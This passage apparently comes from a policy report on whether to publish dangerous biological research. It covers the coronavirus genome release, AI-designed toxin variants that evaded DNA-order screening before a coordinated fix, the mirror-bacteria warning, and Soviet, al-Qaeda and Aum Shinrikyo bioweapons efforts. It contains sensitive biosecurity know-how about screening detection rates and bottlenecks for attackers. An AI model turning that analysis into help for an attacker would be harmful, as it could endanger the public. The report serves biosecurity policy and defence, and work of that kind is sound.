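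The harm to testing is clearer. Thai scientists found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan but had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. The outbreak grew 100- to 200-fold between 2 and 30 January, according to Chinese data cited by the Associated Press. At a steady rate, it would have grown four- or fivefold in the nine days before the genome's release. The genome alone would not have stopped this growth, and China held back detailed patient data for at least two more weeks. Earlier news that the virus spread between people would probably have done more to contain it. Many governments also wasted weeks after they had all this information.

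### Why an outbreak changes the calculation

The genome of a virus that is already spreading gives attackers very little, because they could get the virus from a patient, and releasing the virus would add little to the epidemic. Defenders can start using the genome the day it is published.

The earlier break-even formula shows how large the difference is. In its first example, with no natural threat, defenders had to cut losses by 17% for publication to break even. If a natural outbreak has already begun, a cut of only about 0.2% offsets the same increase in the risk of attack. The success of open sharing in January 2020 is therefore weak evidence for publishing the details of a laboratory-made virus that attackers could not get any other way.

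Arnon's toxin falls somewhere between the two. It had occurred naturally and could occur again, which was a reason to help doctors recognise it. But it wasn't causing an outbreak, and an attacker couldn't simply collect it from a hospital.

### Selective sharing: a flaw in DNA screening

In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to wonder whether AI could defeat the software that DNA companies use to check orders for dangerous genes. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that it could, and told the leaders of two large DNA companies. They then formed a group, including makers of screening software, to fix the problem before announcing anything. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes borrowing this procedure from computer security, where coordinated disclosure is routine. The paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein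 design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* in October 2025, about two years after the project began.

The group had to decide whom it could tell. Jake Beal, who worked on the repair at the research company BBN, reasoned that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to include. He saw "no point in trying to erect a door behind them". In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, these people effectively already had the knowledge, so telling them added little risk.

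Before any updates, one screening tool flagged only about 23% of the altered proteins, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. The makers of three of the four tools then updated them (Schneier, 2025, *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*). eWeek puts average detection after the updates at 72%, while Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the tools missed only about 3% of variants. The two figures probably cover different groups, since many of the variants the tools missed were unlikely to work as toxins and the 3% appears to refer to the more plausible ones.

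This meets the standard for a documented benefit, because companies changed products that others rely on and the reason is on record. It is harder to say how much safer anyone became. The team made none of the proteins, so it is unclear whether any would have been dangerous. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the two DNA companies, said that "close to zero" people had ever tried to make malicious proteins. The repair also won't last indefinitely. The security specialist Bruce Schneier expects AI's ability to create dangerous things to improve faster than the ability to detect them, and Horvitz compared the screening software to an operating system that needs constant updates.

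The repairs came before publication, so they count in favour of the private disclosure. Publication informed everyone else, including governments and companies outside the group, that screening had this weakness and that makers could reduce it.

Private disclosure worked here partly because this biological defence is software, which a few companies could repair quickly. There is no equivalent group to warn about a new virus that has no vaccine. Private disclosure also does nothing about DNA companies that don't screen their orders.

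### Who gets the details

*Science* published the finding without the most sensitive data and software. These went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that works on DNA screening. Applicants must say who they are and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity specialists reviews their requests. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the arrangement as the first case, to the company's knowledge, of a leading scientific journal formally endorsing tiered access to manage an information hazard.

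Neither organisation appears to have published the number of requests or refusals. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the committee is keeping out anyone dangerous or obstructing ordinary researchers. IBBIS is also less neutral than the third party Keim had in mind, because one of its staff, Tessa Alexanian, co-wrote the paper.

Still, the arrangement partly answers an objection from the bird flu dispute, when officials gave up on managed access because nobody thought it could be ready in time. Managed access now exists for one paper, with a custodian, rules and funding. The bird flu data would have been harder to manage, but officials in a similar dispute would now have an existing institution to work from.

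Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose extending controlled access to AI tools for biology, with stricter conditions for riskier tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) pairs their proposal with an article in *Science* about governing the biological data used to train such tools. Medicine has a precedent, since researchers routinely apply to committees for access to patients' genetic data. Those committees protect privacy, though, and usually approve researchers with institutional backing. A security committee also has to judge intentions, and scientists at little-known institutions or in countries under suspicion are likely to find it harder to get access.

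### Early warning: mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published an appeal in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, against creating mirror bacteria, which would consist of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. They feared that immune systems might fail to recognise the bacteria and that they could spread among people, animals and plants with little to stop them. Nobody had yet made one, and the scientists thought that doing so was at least a decade away. They asked researchers not to try and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

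The signatories included Esvelt and Inglesby, who had criticised earlier publications, but also scientists who had wanted to build mirror cells. Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had worked towards one with US government funding before giving up the goal. The support of such scientists made the appeal more credible than a complaint from outsiders, and meant that some of the people most able to build mirror cells had already agreed not to.

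Most of the policy response has been voluntary. Scientists and officials met at the Pasteur Institute in Paris in June 2025 to discuss the risk, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror-image organisms. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* lists mirror life among the fields for which RAND's biosecurity centre needed disclosure rules. It is harder to decide which earlier steps to restrict. Chemists make mirror-image molecules as possible drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and some worry that a ban aimed at mirror-image bacteria will spread to their work.

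The main objection to the appeal is that it was an attention hazard. It publicised the possibility that one kind of organism might be exceptionally destructive, and a technical report of about 300 pages explained why. There are precedents. Lewis and colleagues write that the international ban on biological weapons in the 1920s helped convince Japan that they were worth having, and that American alarm about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme.

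Mirror bacteria differ from those weapons because no attacker can make them. When the appeal appeared, the people working towards them were scientists with harmless aims, and without a warning they might have continued and published each step. The possible danger was also already public, since *Wired* had discussed it in 2010. No attacker is known to have taken an interest in mirror bacteria since the appeal, but two years is too short for this to mean much.

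The objection will become stronger if the technology becomes easier, because someone in 2040 can still read the 2024 warning and may by then be able to act on it. The appeal therefore makes sense mainly if it slows the work that would lead to mirror bacteria, and not just the final step. The warning could have revealed less by omitting the technical report, but then sceptical scientists would have had little reason to accept a burdensome restriction. On balance the warning looks justified, because the most likely alternative was that researchers would discover the danger by creating mirror bacteria.

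### How the four compare

| Alternative | Speed of defence | Cost to science | Durability of the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding the botulinum sequence | More than two years to get the bacteria to the CDC, then less than a year to test antitoxin | Other laboratories could not check the claim or improve their tests | Fourteen months after the announcement |
| Delaying the coronavirus genome | Vaccine design settled two days after release | Up to two weeks lost for tests and vaccines | Nine days after the first government laboratory had the full genome |
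| Telling the screening companies first | Most tools updated before publication | Researchers must apply for the details; effect unknown | Details still restricted, but experts could repeat the work |
| Warning about mirror bacteria | Restraint began before the danger existed | One research goal given up, with possible limits on related chemistry | No secret to keep |

How quickly defenders responded depended on whether the information reached people who could act on it. In the screening case, sharing it with a private group was enough because the group included the companies that had to make the repair. In January 2020, nobody had a list of everyone who needed the information, so only a public release reached them all.

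A finding also needs to stay secret only until a defence is ready. The researchers could keep their work secret while the screening companies updated their software. A vaccine against a new pathogen might take many years, far longer than the botulinum sequence or the coronavirus genome stayed secret. Withholding is therefore least dependable where defenders would need it most, such as for a contagious laboratory-made virus with no vaccine.

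For those findings, deciding whether to do the experiment matters more than deciding what to publish. The *Living Framework* procedure calls for RAND's scientists to look for information hazards before managers approve a project, again within eight weeks of its start, and once more at the end. Checks like these could have started the bird flu dispute before there were any results to leak. They could not have helped Arnon, whose discovery came from a sick baby rather than a planned experiment.

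## What weapons programmes and terrorist groups took from published science

There is no public evidence that any of the disputed papers described so far helped an attacker, but those are only the papers that scientists were already worried about. The Soviet Union and al-Qaeda both used published work in their attempts to make biological weapons, though almost none of it was the kind that journal editors argue over.

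Publications can give an attacker the idea of using biological weapons, or supply knowledge that helps make them. The table grades the main cases on both.

| Attacker | Where the idea came from | Usable knowledge from publications | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, from 1928 | The army's chemical weapons agency | None shown | A working programme |
| Soviet Union, after 1945 | Partly American writing on biological warfare | Yes | A larger programme with many weapons |
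| Soviet Union, from about 1971 | Western genetics, through a Soviet scientist | Yes, for research | The largest programme ever built |
| Al-Qaeda, 1999–2001 | American public warnings, by its own account | Some background | No weapon |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–1995 | Its own leaders | None shown | Failure, then a switch to chemicals |
| The 2001 anthrax letters | None shown | None shown | Five deaths |

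### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union began its biological weapons programme by secret decree in 1928, on the recommendation of the head of the army's chemical weapons agency. Disease had caused Russian armies more casualties than weapons had in three recent wars, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) notes that no other country had such a programme at the time, so Soviet leaders were not copying a rival.

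Publications mattered more after the Second World War. Theodor Rosebury, a leading scientist in the American wartime programme, wrote an article and a book about biological warfare soon after the war. Some former Soviet weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg, who interviewed them for a joint history, that Rosebury's writing was the main reason the Soviet government strengthened its programme in the 1950s. His writing also seems to have been of practical use, because it stressed the method of spreading germs that later became standard. Leitenberg adds that the US Defense Department carelessly released technical details of its own weapons, which the Soviet Union apparently obtained and copied.

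The scientists may have overrated Rosebury's influence. Zilinskas gives two other reasons for the expansion. The Red Army had captured staff of Japan's programme in 1945, and Moscow had learned that the United States, Britain and Canada were running a joint programme. The civilian scientists who later talked about the Soviet programme were not cleared to know how leaders made such decisions, and the documents are still secret. Their testimony is good evidence of what insiders believed, but weaker evidence of what persuaded the government.

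By the late 1960s the Soviet programme was stagnating, and one of its scientists later claimed that the military had considered closing it. Part of the trouble was Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose false theories Stalin and then Khrushchev backed. For decades the state had forbidden biologists to teach or apply ordinary genetics, so most Soviet microbiologists in the early 1970s did not understand molecular biology and could have made little use of the Western papers then appearing.

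Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious chemist with many contacts in the West, persuaded the leadership to change course. In 1970 or early 1971 he wrote a memorandum urging the Communist Party's Central Committee to apply modern biotechnology to weapons. Former weapons scientists described him as the most influential person behind the new programme, though several thought he cared little about weapons and saw it as a way to gain political power and direct money to scientists he favoured. According to a story that may be apocryphal, he remarked that the party would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon.

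Zilinskas infers that Ovchinnikov heard about the new genetics from his Western contacts. The evidence is better for a colleague, Aleksandr Baev, who recalled learning what was coming from a 1969 paper in *Nature* and news of American research funding. But Baev was describing how he came to set up his own research, not how the government decided to expand the weapons programme.

The dates suggest that Western science raised Soviet leaders' expectations before it provided a method their scientists could use. The leadership approved the expansion by the end of 1971, but the papers that Baev regarded as the start of genetic engineering came out in 1972 and 1973. Soviet weapons scientists then spent nearly two decades trying to apply the new techniques, but Leitenberg reports that in 1990 the stockpiles still consisted of germs without genetic modification.

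Soviet leaders also had military reasons to expand their programme. They distrusted President Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States would give up biological weapons, and security officials told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme was continuing in secret. American agencies encouraged this belief for a time by sending false messages through a double agent. Leitenberg interviewed Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the messages had not affected the decision to expand.

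The Soviet Union would probably have learned how to make the weapons themselves without published research. By the time Rosebury published, it had prisoners from the Japanese programme, an intelligence service and twenty years of its own experience. It could not have developed modern genetics nearly as quickly without Western papers, because Lysenko had crippled the field there. But no plausible publication policy would have kept those papers from Soviet readers, since they were basic research on which much of modern medicine now depends. The US government could, however, have kept the American weapons reports secret with almost no harm to medicine.

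Iraq ran a covert biological weapons programme from 1974, and United Nations inspectors confirmed it in 1995. Its existence does not show what Iraqi scientists learned from journals, so this report does not count Iraq as evidence for either side.

### Al-Qaeda and the warnings it heard

The best-documented case of an attention hazard involves al-Qaeda. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Muhammad Atif, the group's military chief, that biological weapons were extremely dangerous, but that al-Qaeda had become aware of them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how simple they were to make. The message was on a computer that a *Wall Street Journal* reporter bought in Kabul after the American invasion of Afghanistan, and which the seller said came from Atif's office. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point,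 which reproduces much of the message, dates the start of al-Qaeda's programme to May 1999.

Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, traces the remark to William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television and said the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. A photograph of him with the bag reportedly turned up in Afghanistan. Leitenberg considers Cohen's claim greatly exaggerated. If he is right, the warning attracted al-Qaeda partly because it made the weapons sound much easier to use than they were.

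George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time, thought al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Bin Laden had also declared in 1998, before al-Zawahiri's message, that acquiring such weapons was a religious duty. This is compatible with al-Zawahiri's account, because the Tokyo attack could have interested al-Qaeda in unconventional weapons generally, and American warnings could then have drawn its attention to biological weapons. Al-Zawahiri is the better witness on the effect of the warnings, because he was explaining the group's own thinking in a private message to a colleague.

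The warnings came from politicians and officials, so a journal's security review would not have stopped them. They also differed from the 2024 appeal to scientists to stop working towards mirror bacteria, which nobody could yet make. Cohen told a general audience that a weapon was cheap and devastating, and he could have argued for better defences without saying so.

Published science did play a part once al-Zawahiri was interested. He read most of a Western book on the subject and called it useful. He then followed its references to other books and journal articles, and asked Atif to find someone who could get them. This meets the earlier standard for documented misuse, because his reading changed what he tried to do next.

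At a training camp near Kandahar, however, American forces found 11 books and 21 journal papers that the group had collected, nearly all from the 1950s and 1960s. Leitenberg judged that about half of the books were too historical or general to be of much practical use, but that some of the other books and some of the papers could have helped. Nearly all of the material predated genetic engineering, and therefore the experiments that journals and governments have argued over since 2001. People starting from nothing need the basics first, and libraries had held those for decades.

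Al-Zawahiri didn't think reading would be enough, and in the same message he called finding a specialist "the fastest, safest, and cheapest way". The programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first specialist was Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist with a doctorate, who used his professional standing to visit a secure laboratory in Europe but failed to get what he had gone for. He complained about money and, according to Leitenberg, was not prepared to do the laboratory work himself. Al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000.

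His replacement, Yazid Sufaat, was a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree. He spent several months on the project in Afghanistan in 2001, before the American invasion that autumn forced him to leave. He then tried to restart the work in Indonesia, but the man he approached at a research institute there refused to help. Malaysian police arrested Sufaat in December 2001 and held him for almost seven years.

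### How far al-Qaeda got

American officials have disagreed about how close the group came. In February 2002 the general commanding US forces in Afghanistan said that searches of more than 110 sites had found evidence that the group wanted such weapons, but not that it could make them. A year later Tenet told the Senate that bin Laden had a "sophisticated" capability. In 2005 a presidential commission reported that the programme had been more advanced than analysts believed before the war, though it added that some of the reporting might be unreliable. Leitenberg examined the declassified documents and concluded that the group had probably not begun laboratory work.

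Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, takes the programme much more seriously, arguing that al-Qaeda had ambition, intent and even technical capability, but failed because the United States and its allies kept destroying its laboratories and capturing its people. A former CIA officer who led the agency's work on the subject described the effort as methodical and professional.

The invasion clearly ended the programme, so nobody can say what Sufaat would have achieved with five more years. But some of Harmouch's evidence for technical capability is weak. Harmouch describes a London flat that police raided in 2003 as a toxin laboratory, but Leitenberg reports that government scientists found no toxin there and that an official wrongly told the police they had. Harmouch also presents Ahmed and Sufaat as successful recruits, although al-Zawahiri was dissatisfied with Ahmed, and Sufaat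 had modest qualifications and little time. The documents suggest that the project was small and poorly funded, and that war interrupted it early.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had most of what al-Qaeda lacked. The apocalyptic cult, which began in Tokyo in the 1980s, had about 10,000 members in Japan, including scientists and doctors. It had its own buildings and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Between 1990 and 1995 it tried repeatedly to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin but, as far as anyone knows, made no one ill.

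Most of what outsiders know about this work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. His team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the nerve gas, because it had killed people, and had apparently never questioned the members closely about biological weapons. The interviews came more than a decade after the events, so memories may have faded. The prisoners may also have had reasons to play down what they did.

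Aum Shinrikyo got the idea of using botulinum from one of its members, not from a paper. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to kill a lawyer and asked his disciples to name the most potent poison. The one who answered botulinum could have known that from any textbook. After the cult did badly in the 1990 elections, Asahara ordered his followers to acquire botulinum.

Aum Shinrikyo's programme has one possible link to the research literature. Two members said the cult had hoped to use genetic engineering, and Danzig's team suggested they might have had a published technique in mind. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the team's study, calls the theory plausible but speculative and thinks the work was almost certainly beyond the cult's abilities. Researchers at the university where the head of the programme had trained were working on the technique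 at about that time, so he could have heard about it from them. Even if the theory is right, the publication may have made no difference.

The cult's problems had much to do with weak expertise and poor organisation. Seiichi Endo, who headed the programme, had studied viruses, but the cult was working with bacteria. A dozen or so trusted insiders did much of the sensitive work, and some exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Members often lost interest in one project and took up another. Japanese police were very slow to act against the cult, but whenever they came close, its leaders panicked and shelved the work, sometimes dismantling whole facilities.

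The cult did make nerve gas, which it used in 1994 and 1995 to kill about 20 people. Danzig explained the contrast by saying that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but for bacteria "you need to have a hands-on feel".

Asahara concluded from the failures that American officials had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time. Bleek doubts that the officials intended this, but the same kind of alarm that attracted al-Qaeda may also have kept Aum pursuing these weapons unsuccessfully for several years. Counting this as a benefit would be unwise, because the cult eventually found a weapon that worked, and another group might have had better microbiologists.

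Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took the case as evidence that mass-casualty bioterrorism may be far more difficult than many people claim. Danzig was more worried that the cult kept returning to biological weapons after every failure. He compared the threat from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but one is loaded. Both readings are reasonable. Aum's failures show that money, scientists and determination are not enough, but one cult this chaotic is a poor guide to what a disciplined group could do.

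### The 2001 anthrax letters

The deadliest biological attack in the United States took place in autumn 2001, when someone posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and members of Congress, killing five people. The letters included Islamist slogans, and many people at first suspected al-Qaeda. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist employed by the US government to research defences against biological weapons, had acted alone (Peter Bergen, CTC Sentinel, 2026).

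The FBI still holds that conclusion, but the case is circumstantial and no court has tested it. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and some of his colleagues never believed he was guilty. In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. The Justice Department replied that it had also relied on other evidence, including Ivins's behaviour and his unexplained late hours in the laboratory.

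If the FBI is right that Bruce Ivins sent the 2001 anthrax letters, there is no evidence that published research helped him. He had decades of practice and access to dangerous material through his job, and would have learned little from a journal.

The case is a bigger problem for managed access, because Ivins had passed his employer's checks. Vetting greatly reduces the number of people who can see sensitive information, but those who pass are also the most able to use it. Someone who passes a check when they apply may also become a risk ten years later. Ahmed's trip to Europe raises a similar problem, because a laboratory received him as a fellow professional while he was working for al-Qaeda.

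Cases like Ivins's are arguments for monitoring people after they get access and recording who sees what, but they are not good arguments for publishing research instead of restricting access to it. If every paper had been public, Ivins would have been just as dangerous, and so would anyone else who could follow the papers. The greater danger in his case came from his access to material and equipment, which a custodian of research data does not provide.

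Despite his expertise, the attacker killed fewer people than many gunmen have. CTC Sentinel compares the letters with the 2016 shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, where a man with no terrorist training killed 49 people. This supports Ron Fouchier's view that terrorists have much easier options, at least if they don't want to start a pandemic.

### Why reading was not enough

The leading explanation for these failures is that the groups lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only with practice. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University developed the argument from interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists. In an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she explains that experienced scientists judge by sight and feel whether an experiment is going well. They often can't put this into words,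 and may not realise they are doing anything a newcomer would not.

One of her examples is a Soviet laboratory founded in the 1970s with some of the country's best virologists. Experienced weapons scientists from another laboratory trained them, but they still needed about five years to learn weapons work. American veterans, who had started from nothing, told her that they had needed about twenty years to feel they understood the germs well enough to use them as weapons. She also found that skill with one germ is of limited help with another, so a group that switches germs largely has to start again.

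Former weapons scientists don't always recognise how much they know. When Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, he said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the work stage by stage. At each stage he thought of more knowledge or another specialist the group would need, and by the end he had changed his mind. Former American weapons scientists reacted in the same way. The sample is small, but this pattern may explain why experts so often tell the public that biological weapons are simple.

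*Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former weapons plant in Kazakhstan, likewise found that success depended on skills the plant's workers had built up through experience, and was "not merely reducible to money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure".

Those people also have to work together. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that collecting the right information and experts does not guarantee success. A programme also needs managers who can coordinate different specialists, and people who will admit mistakes. Secrecy makes it harder to coordinate and to admit mistakes. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a discussion of her later book, describes how Soviet central planning and political interference led some scientists to fake results, much as Aum's leaders did for Asahara.

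The argument has limits. The Soviet Union produced weapons on an enormous scale despite its faked results, so a state with enough money and time can overcome these barriers. An army wants weapons that perform predictably in war, but a terrorist may settle for less, so a small group might need less time than the five or twenty years state scientists took. Aum and al-Qaeda concentrated on anthrax and botulinum toxin, which do not spread from person to person, and we can learn little from their failures about the contagious viruses that most worry Kevin Esvelt.

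If the main obstacle is tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice, then publishing a method does little to help a group that lacks it. Al-Qaeda's records fit this well, since al-Zawahiri found books easily but could not find a competent scientist willing to work for him. Governments may therefore do more to stop such groups by watching whom they try to hire than by restricting what they can read.

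### Are the barriers falling?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's critics reply that her evidence comes from an earlier period in biology. Harmouch argues that cheap gene-editing kits, commercial DNA synthesis and automated laboratory equipment are removing the obstacles that once confined biological weapons to states, and that even people with modest training can now make dangerous things. Al-Qaeda has also urged supporters in recent publications to study science at leading universities and set up private laboratories.

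The group may find more suitable recruits than it did in 1999. CTC Sentinel cites a study of 79 terrorists responsible for five major attacks, including September 11. More than half had attended university, and more than half of those had scientific or technical degrees. But engineering was the most common subject, and Aum's experience suggests even training in a related branch of biology may not be enough.

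Most of Harmouch's evidence concerns the price and availability of tools. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this kind of evidence has misled people since the 1980s, because analysts assumed that anyone who could buy the equipment could use it. A cheap kit may build in a skill that users once needed, or it may leave the hardest part of the work untouched, and the only way to find out is to test what people can do with it.

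Discussing gene editing in 2016, Eden and colleagues usefully asked which skills a new tool still requires, which it makes unnecessary, and how often it goes wrong for ordinary users. The answers will differ from tool to tool. Bergen, who thinks past officials exaggerated the terrorist threat, now expects AI and synthetic biology to lower the barriers, though he notes that creating new viruses still takes complex science and special laboratories. Trials that measure how much AI helps novices with laboratory work are a more direct test of this than any historical evidence.

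The Soviet scientists, who had teachers, overcame this barrier in five years, compared with twenty for the Americans, who had none. Good instruction can evidently shorten the time a great deal, but people disagree about whether anything other than an experienced person can provide it.

### The attempts that left no record

Historians know about these programmes largely because of accidents and defections. The Soviet programme had grown to dozens of facilities by 1989, but Western governments did not understand its scale until the director of one of its laboratories defected that year. Three Russian military laboratories remain closed to outsiders, and Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that nobody could tell whether weapons work continued there. Al-Qaeda's message became known because someone stole a computer and sold it to a journalist.

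States with secret weapons programmes are also the most likely to study the literature systematically. A government laboratory could have used any of the disputed papers without outsiders finding out. The al-Qaeda and Aum records are not evidence against this.

People also don't keep records of deciding against something, so historians can't count those who may have read a paper, seen how difficult the work would be and given up. In such cases, publication made an attack less likely. Others may have wasted effort on an exaggerated claim, as Asahara thought he had, and historians can't count them either.

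Officials and journalists have also repeatedly reported biological plots that turned out to involve no biological agent, like the one in London. According to Leitenberg, when researchers examined the cases experts cited most often, several proved to be apocryphal. A list of alleged plots therefore overstates the known threat, although it also omits any plots that remain unknown.

A real attempt at a biological attack can easily go unrecorded. If Aum had given up before it turned to nerve gas, there might be no record that it had ever tried one. In 1990 its members drove around Tokyo spraying what they believed was a deadly toxin near the parliament, the Imperial Palace and an international airport, and the authorities noticed nothing. Three years later neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway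 attack in 1995.

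## Formal reviews, and what the lack of known misuse shows

Two official reviews have tried to weigh the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research as a whole, which histories of single papers and single attackers cannot do. GAO, Congress's audit office, published one in early 2026. NIH commissioned the other from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, during the funding pause that began in 2014. Both reviews cover doing the research as well as publishing it, so many of the risks they discuss are laboratory accidents, and many of the benefits would exist even if scientists had shared the results only privately.

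### Eleven publications, seven reports and eight experts

GAO searched databases of scientific journals for articles from 2019 to 2024 on the risks and benefits of the research. It found 18, of which 11 proved relevant. Seven of those were commentaries and only two were research articles. GAO also read seven main policy reports and interviewed eight experts, who answered as follows:

| Question | Answers from the eight experts |
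|---|---|
| Has the research advanced knowledge of pathogens? | Seven said yes, though one of them called the advances only incremental |
| Has it helped to produce vaccines and drugs? | Four said yes and four said no |
| Does it pose safety and security risks? | Seven said yes; one said that people overstate them |
| Has it definitely caused an illness or outbreak? | Seven named no case; one blamed it for COVID-19 |

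The even split on vaccines and drugs is weak evidence of what most specialists think. GAO chose eight experts from 31 candidates. It chose four because they had written articles that its search had found, and the other four partly for balance, taking two who had publicly stressed the benefits and two who had publicly stressed the risks. The sources also overlap, because half the experts had written articles under review, and one of the policy reports, from 2016, summarises the Gryphon study.

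Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a benefit, so the following claims could all be true. Some of GAO's sources credited the research with adding to a body of knowledge that vaccine developers later drew on. Others gave credit only if developers had used a particular result directly, and they found almost no such cases. One article saw no evidence that experiments on coronaviruses had helped anyone predict an epidemic strain or choose the strain for a COVID-19 vaccine. Another said that no medical product approved in the United States had come directly from the work on bird flu or bat coronaviruses. An expert on the other side replied that the research had made it possible to test quickly whether a COVID-19 vaccine worked.

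No source that GAO reviewed identified an illness, outbreak or pandemic that had definitively resulted from the research. One expert disagreed and thought the research had caused COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt". A second thought a laboratory accident was possible but found other explanations plausible too. Even if the first expert is right, the pandemic would have resulted from an accident rather than from someone misusing a paper.

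GAO's finding is also limited by the sources it used. Its staff reviewed scientific and policy literature but did not search court files, intelligence reports or the records of weapons programmes. The literature treated misuse as a hypothetical danger, and only two sources focused on the risks of publishing. The review therefore confirms that specialists writing about the subject know of no definite case, but it did not investigate whether attackers had used the work.

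### Gryphon and the risk of the next paper

The Gryphon study was much larger; it cost $1.1 million and ran to 1,001 pages, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Over eight months, its analysts examined laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits. They divided misuse into hostile acts at a laboratory and misuse of the information it produces. Only the second depends on publication.

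To judge information risk, Gryphon asked whether someone could use a given kind of result to cause harm, whether scientists had already published a way to obtain it, and which attackers had the ability and motive to use it. If the method was already published, Gryphon counted no remaining risk. Rocco Casagrande, who led the study, presented the results to NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisers, in January 2016. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research Summary* (Casagrande, 2016) reported that minimal information risk remained for influenza, because the methods were already public. Significant risk remained for coronaviruses, although research on them was harder to do at the time.

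An NSABB working group later described the result in more reassuring terms. In its May 2016 draft of NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), the group said that future studies of influenza, SARS and MERS posed a small information risk, because most of the relevant information was already published or attackers had other options. The group may have given those other options more weight than Casagrande did. It added that scientific advances could change the assessment.

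Both documents measure the risk added by the next paper, so further publication looks safer as published dangerous information accumulates. In the earlier example, a publication raises the yearly risk of attack from 1% to 1.2%. Before publication, a reviewer using Gryphon's method would count the extra 0.2 percentage points as a risk of publishing. Three years later, the same reviewer would find that a second paper on the same technique added nothing. The yearly risk would still be 1.2%, but the reviewer would now treat all of it as background risk.

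Gryphon's approach was reasonable because NSABB had to advise on future research, and no decision in 2016 could have withdrawn a paper from 2012. But the finding that little information risk remained for influenza does not show that the earlier influenza papers were safe. It would fit equally well if those papers were harmless or if they had already done all the damage.

Gryphon's approach has a weakness even as a measure of the next paper. It works best when a technique is either public or secret, but a later paper may explain a published technique more clearly and help readers who could not follow the original. Gryphon did consider how simple each technique was, but David Relman, the Stanford microbiologist, still thought the conclusion too confident. According to the January minutes from NSABB (2016), he argued that nobody can know the motives of every possible attacker, and that people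 could misuse new information or new combinations of old information. He also worried that laboratories with poor safety standards would repeat published experiments. Casagrande agreed that many of Relman's scenarios were possible, but thought some would give an attacker little advantage.

### Benefits without numbers

Gryphon found the strongest evidence of benefit in some of the least controversial work. Manufacturers need flu viruses that grow well to make enough seasonal vaccine, and Casagrande reported that nothing could currently replace the research that improves their growth. NSABB's working group listed improving the growth of weakened vaccine strains among the studies that carried no significant risk. Research that gave scientists suitable animals for studying coronavirus disease and testing treatments also had a fairly clear benefit of its own. But the working group noted that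 Gryphon had identified few benefits of pandemic influenza research that other methods could not provide.

Surveillance fell somewhere in between. Gryphon concluded that experiments on animal flu viruses help officials judge which viruses might cause a pandemic and which deserve a vaccine in advance. Other data contribute more to those judgements, but the experimental findings are particularly helpful when a virus has just emerged and little else is known. The working group added that surveillance would need other improvements before officials could make full use of the findings, and that the claim had strong supporters and critics. The Cambodian vaccine decision of 2013 fits Gryphon's description.

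Gryphon's study did not estimate how likely the benefits were or how large they would be, and the working group concluded that nobody could directly compare the risks and benefits of a proposed project. The group regretted the lack of numbers but thought that Gryphon might have done as well as the available information allowed.

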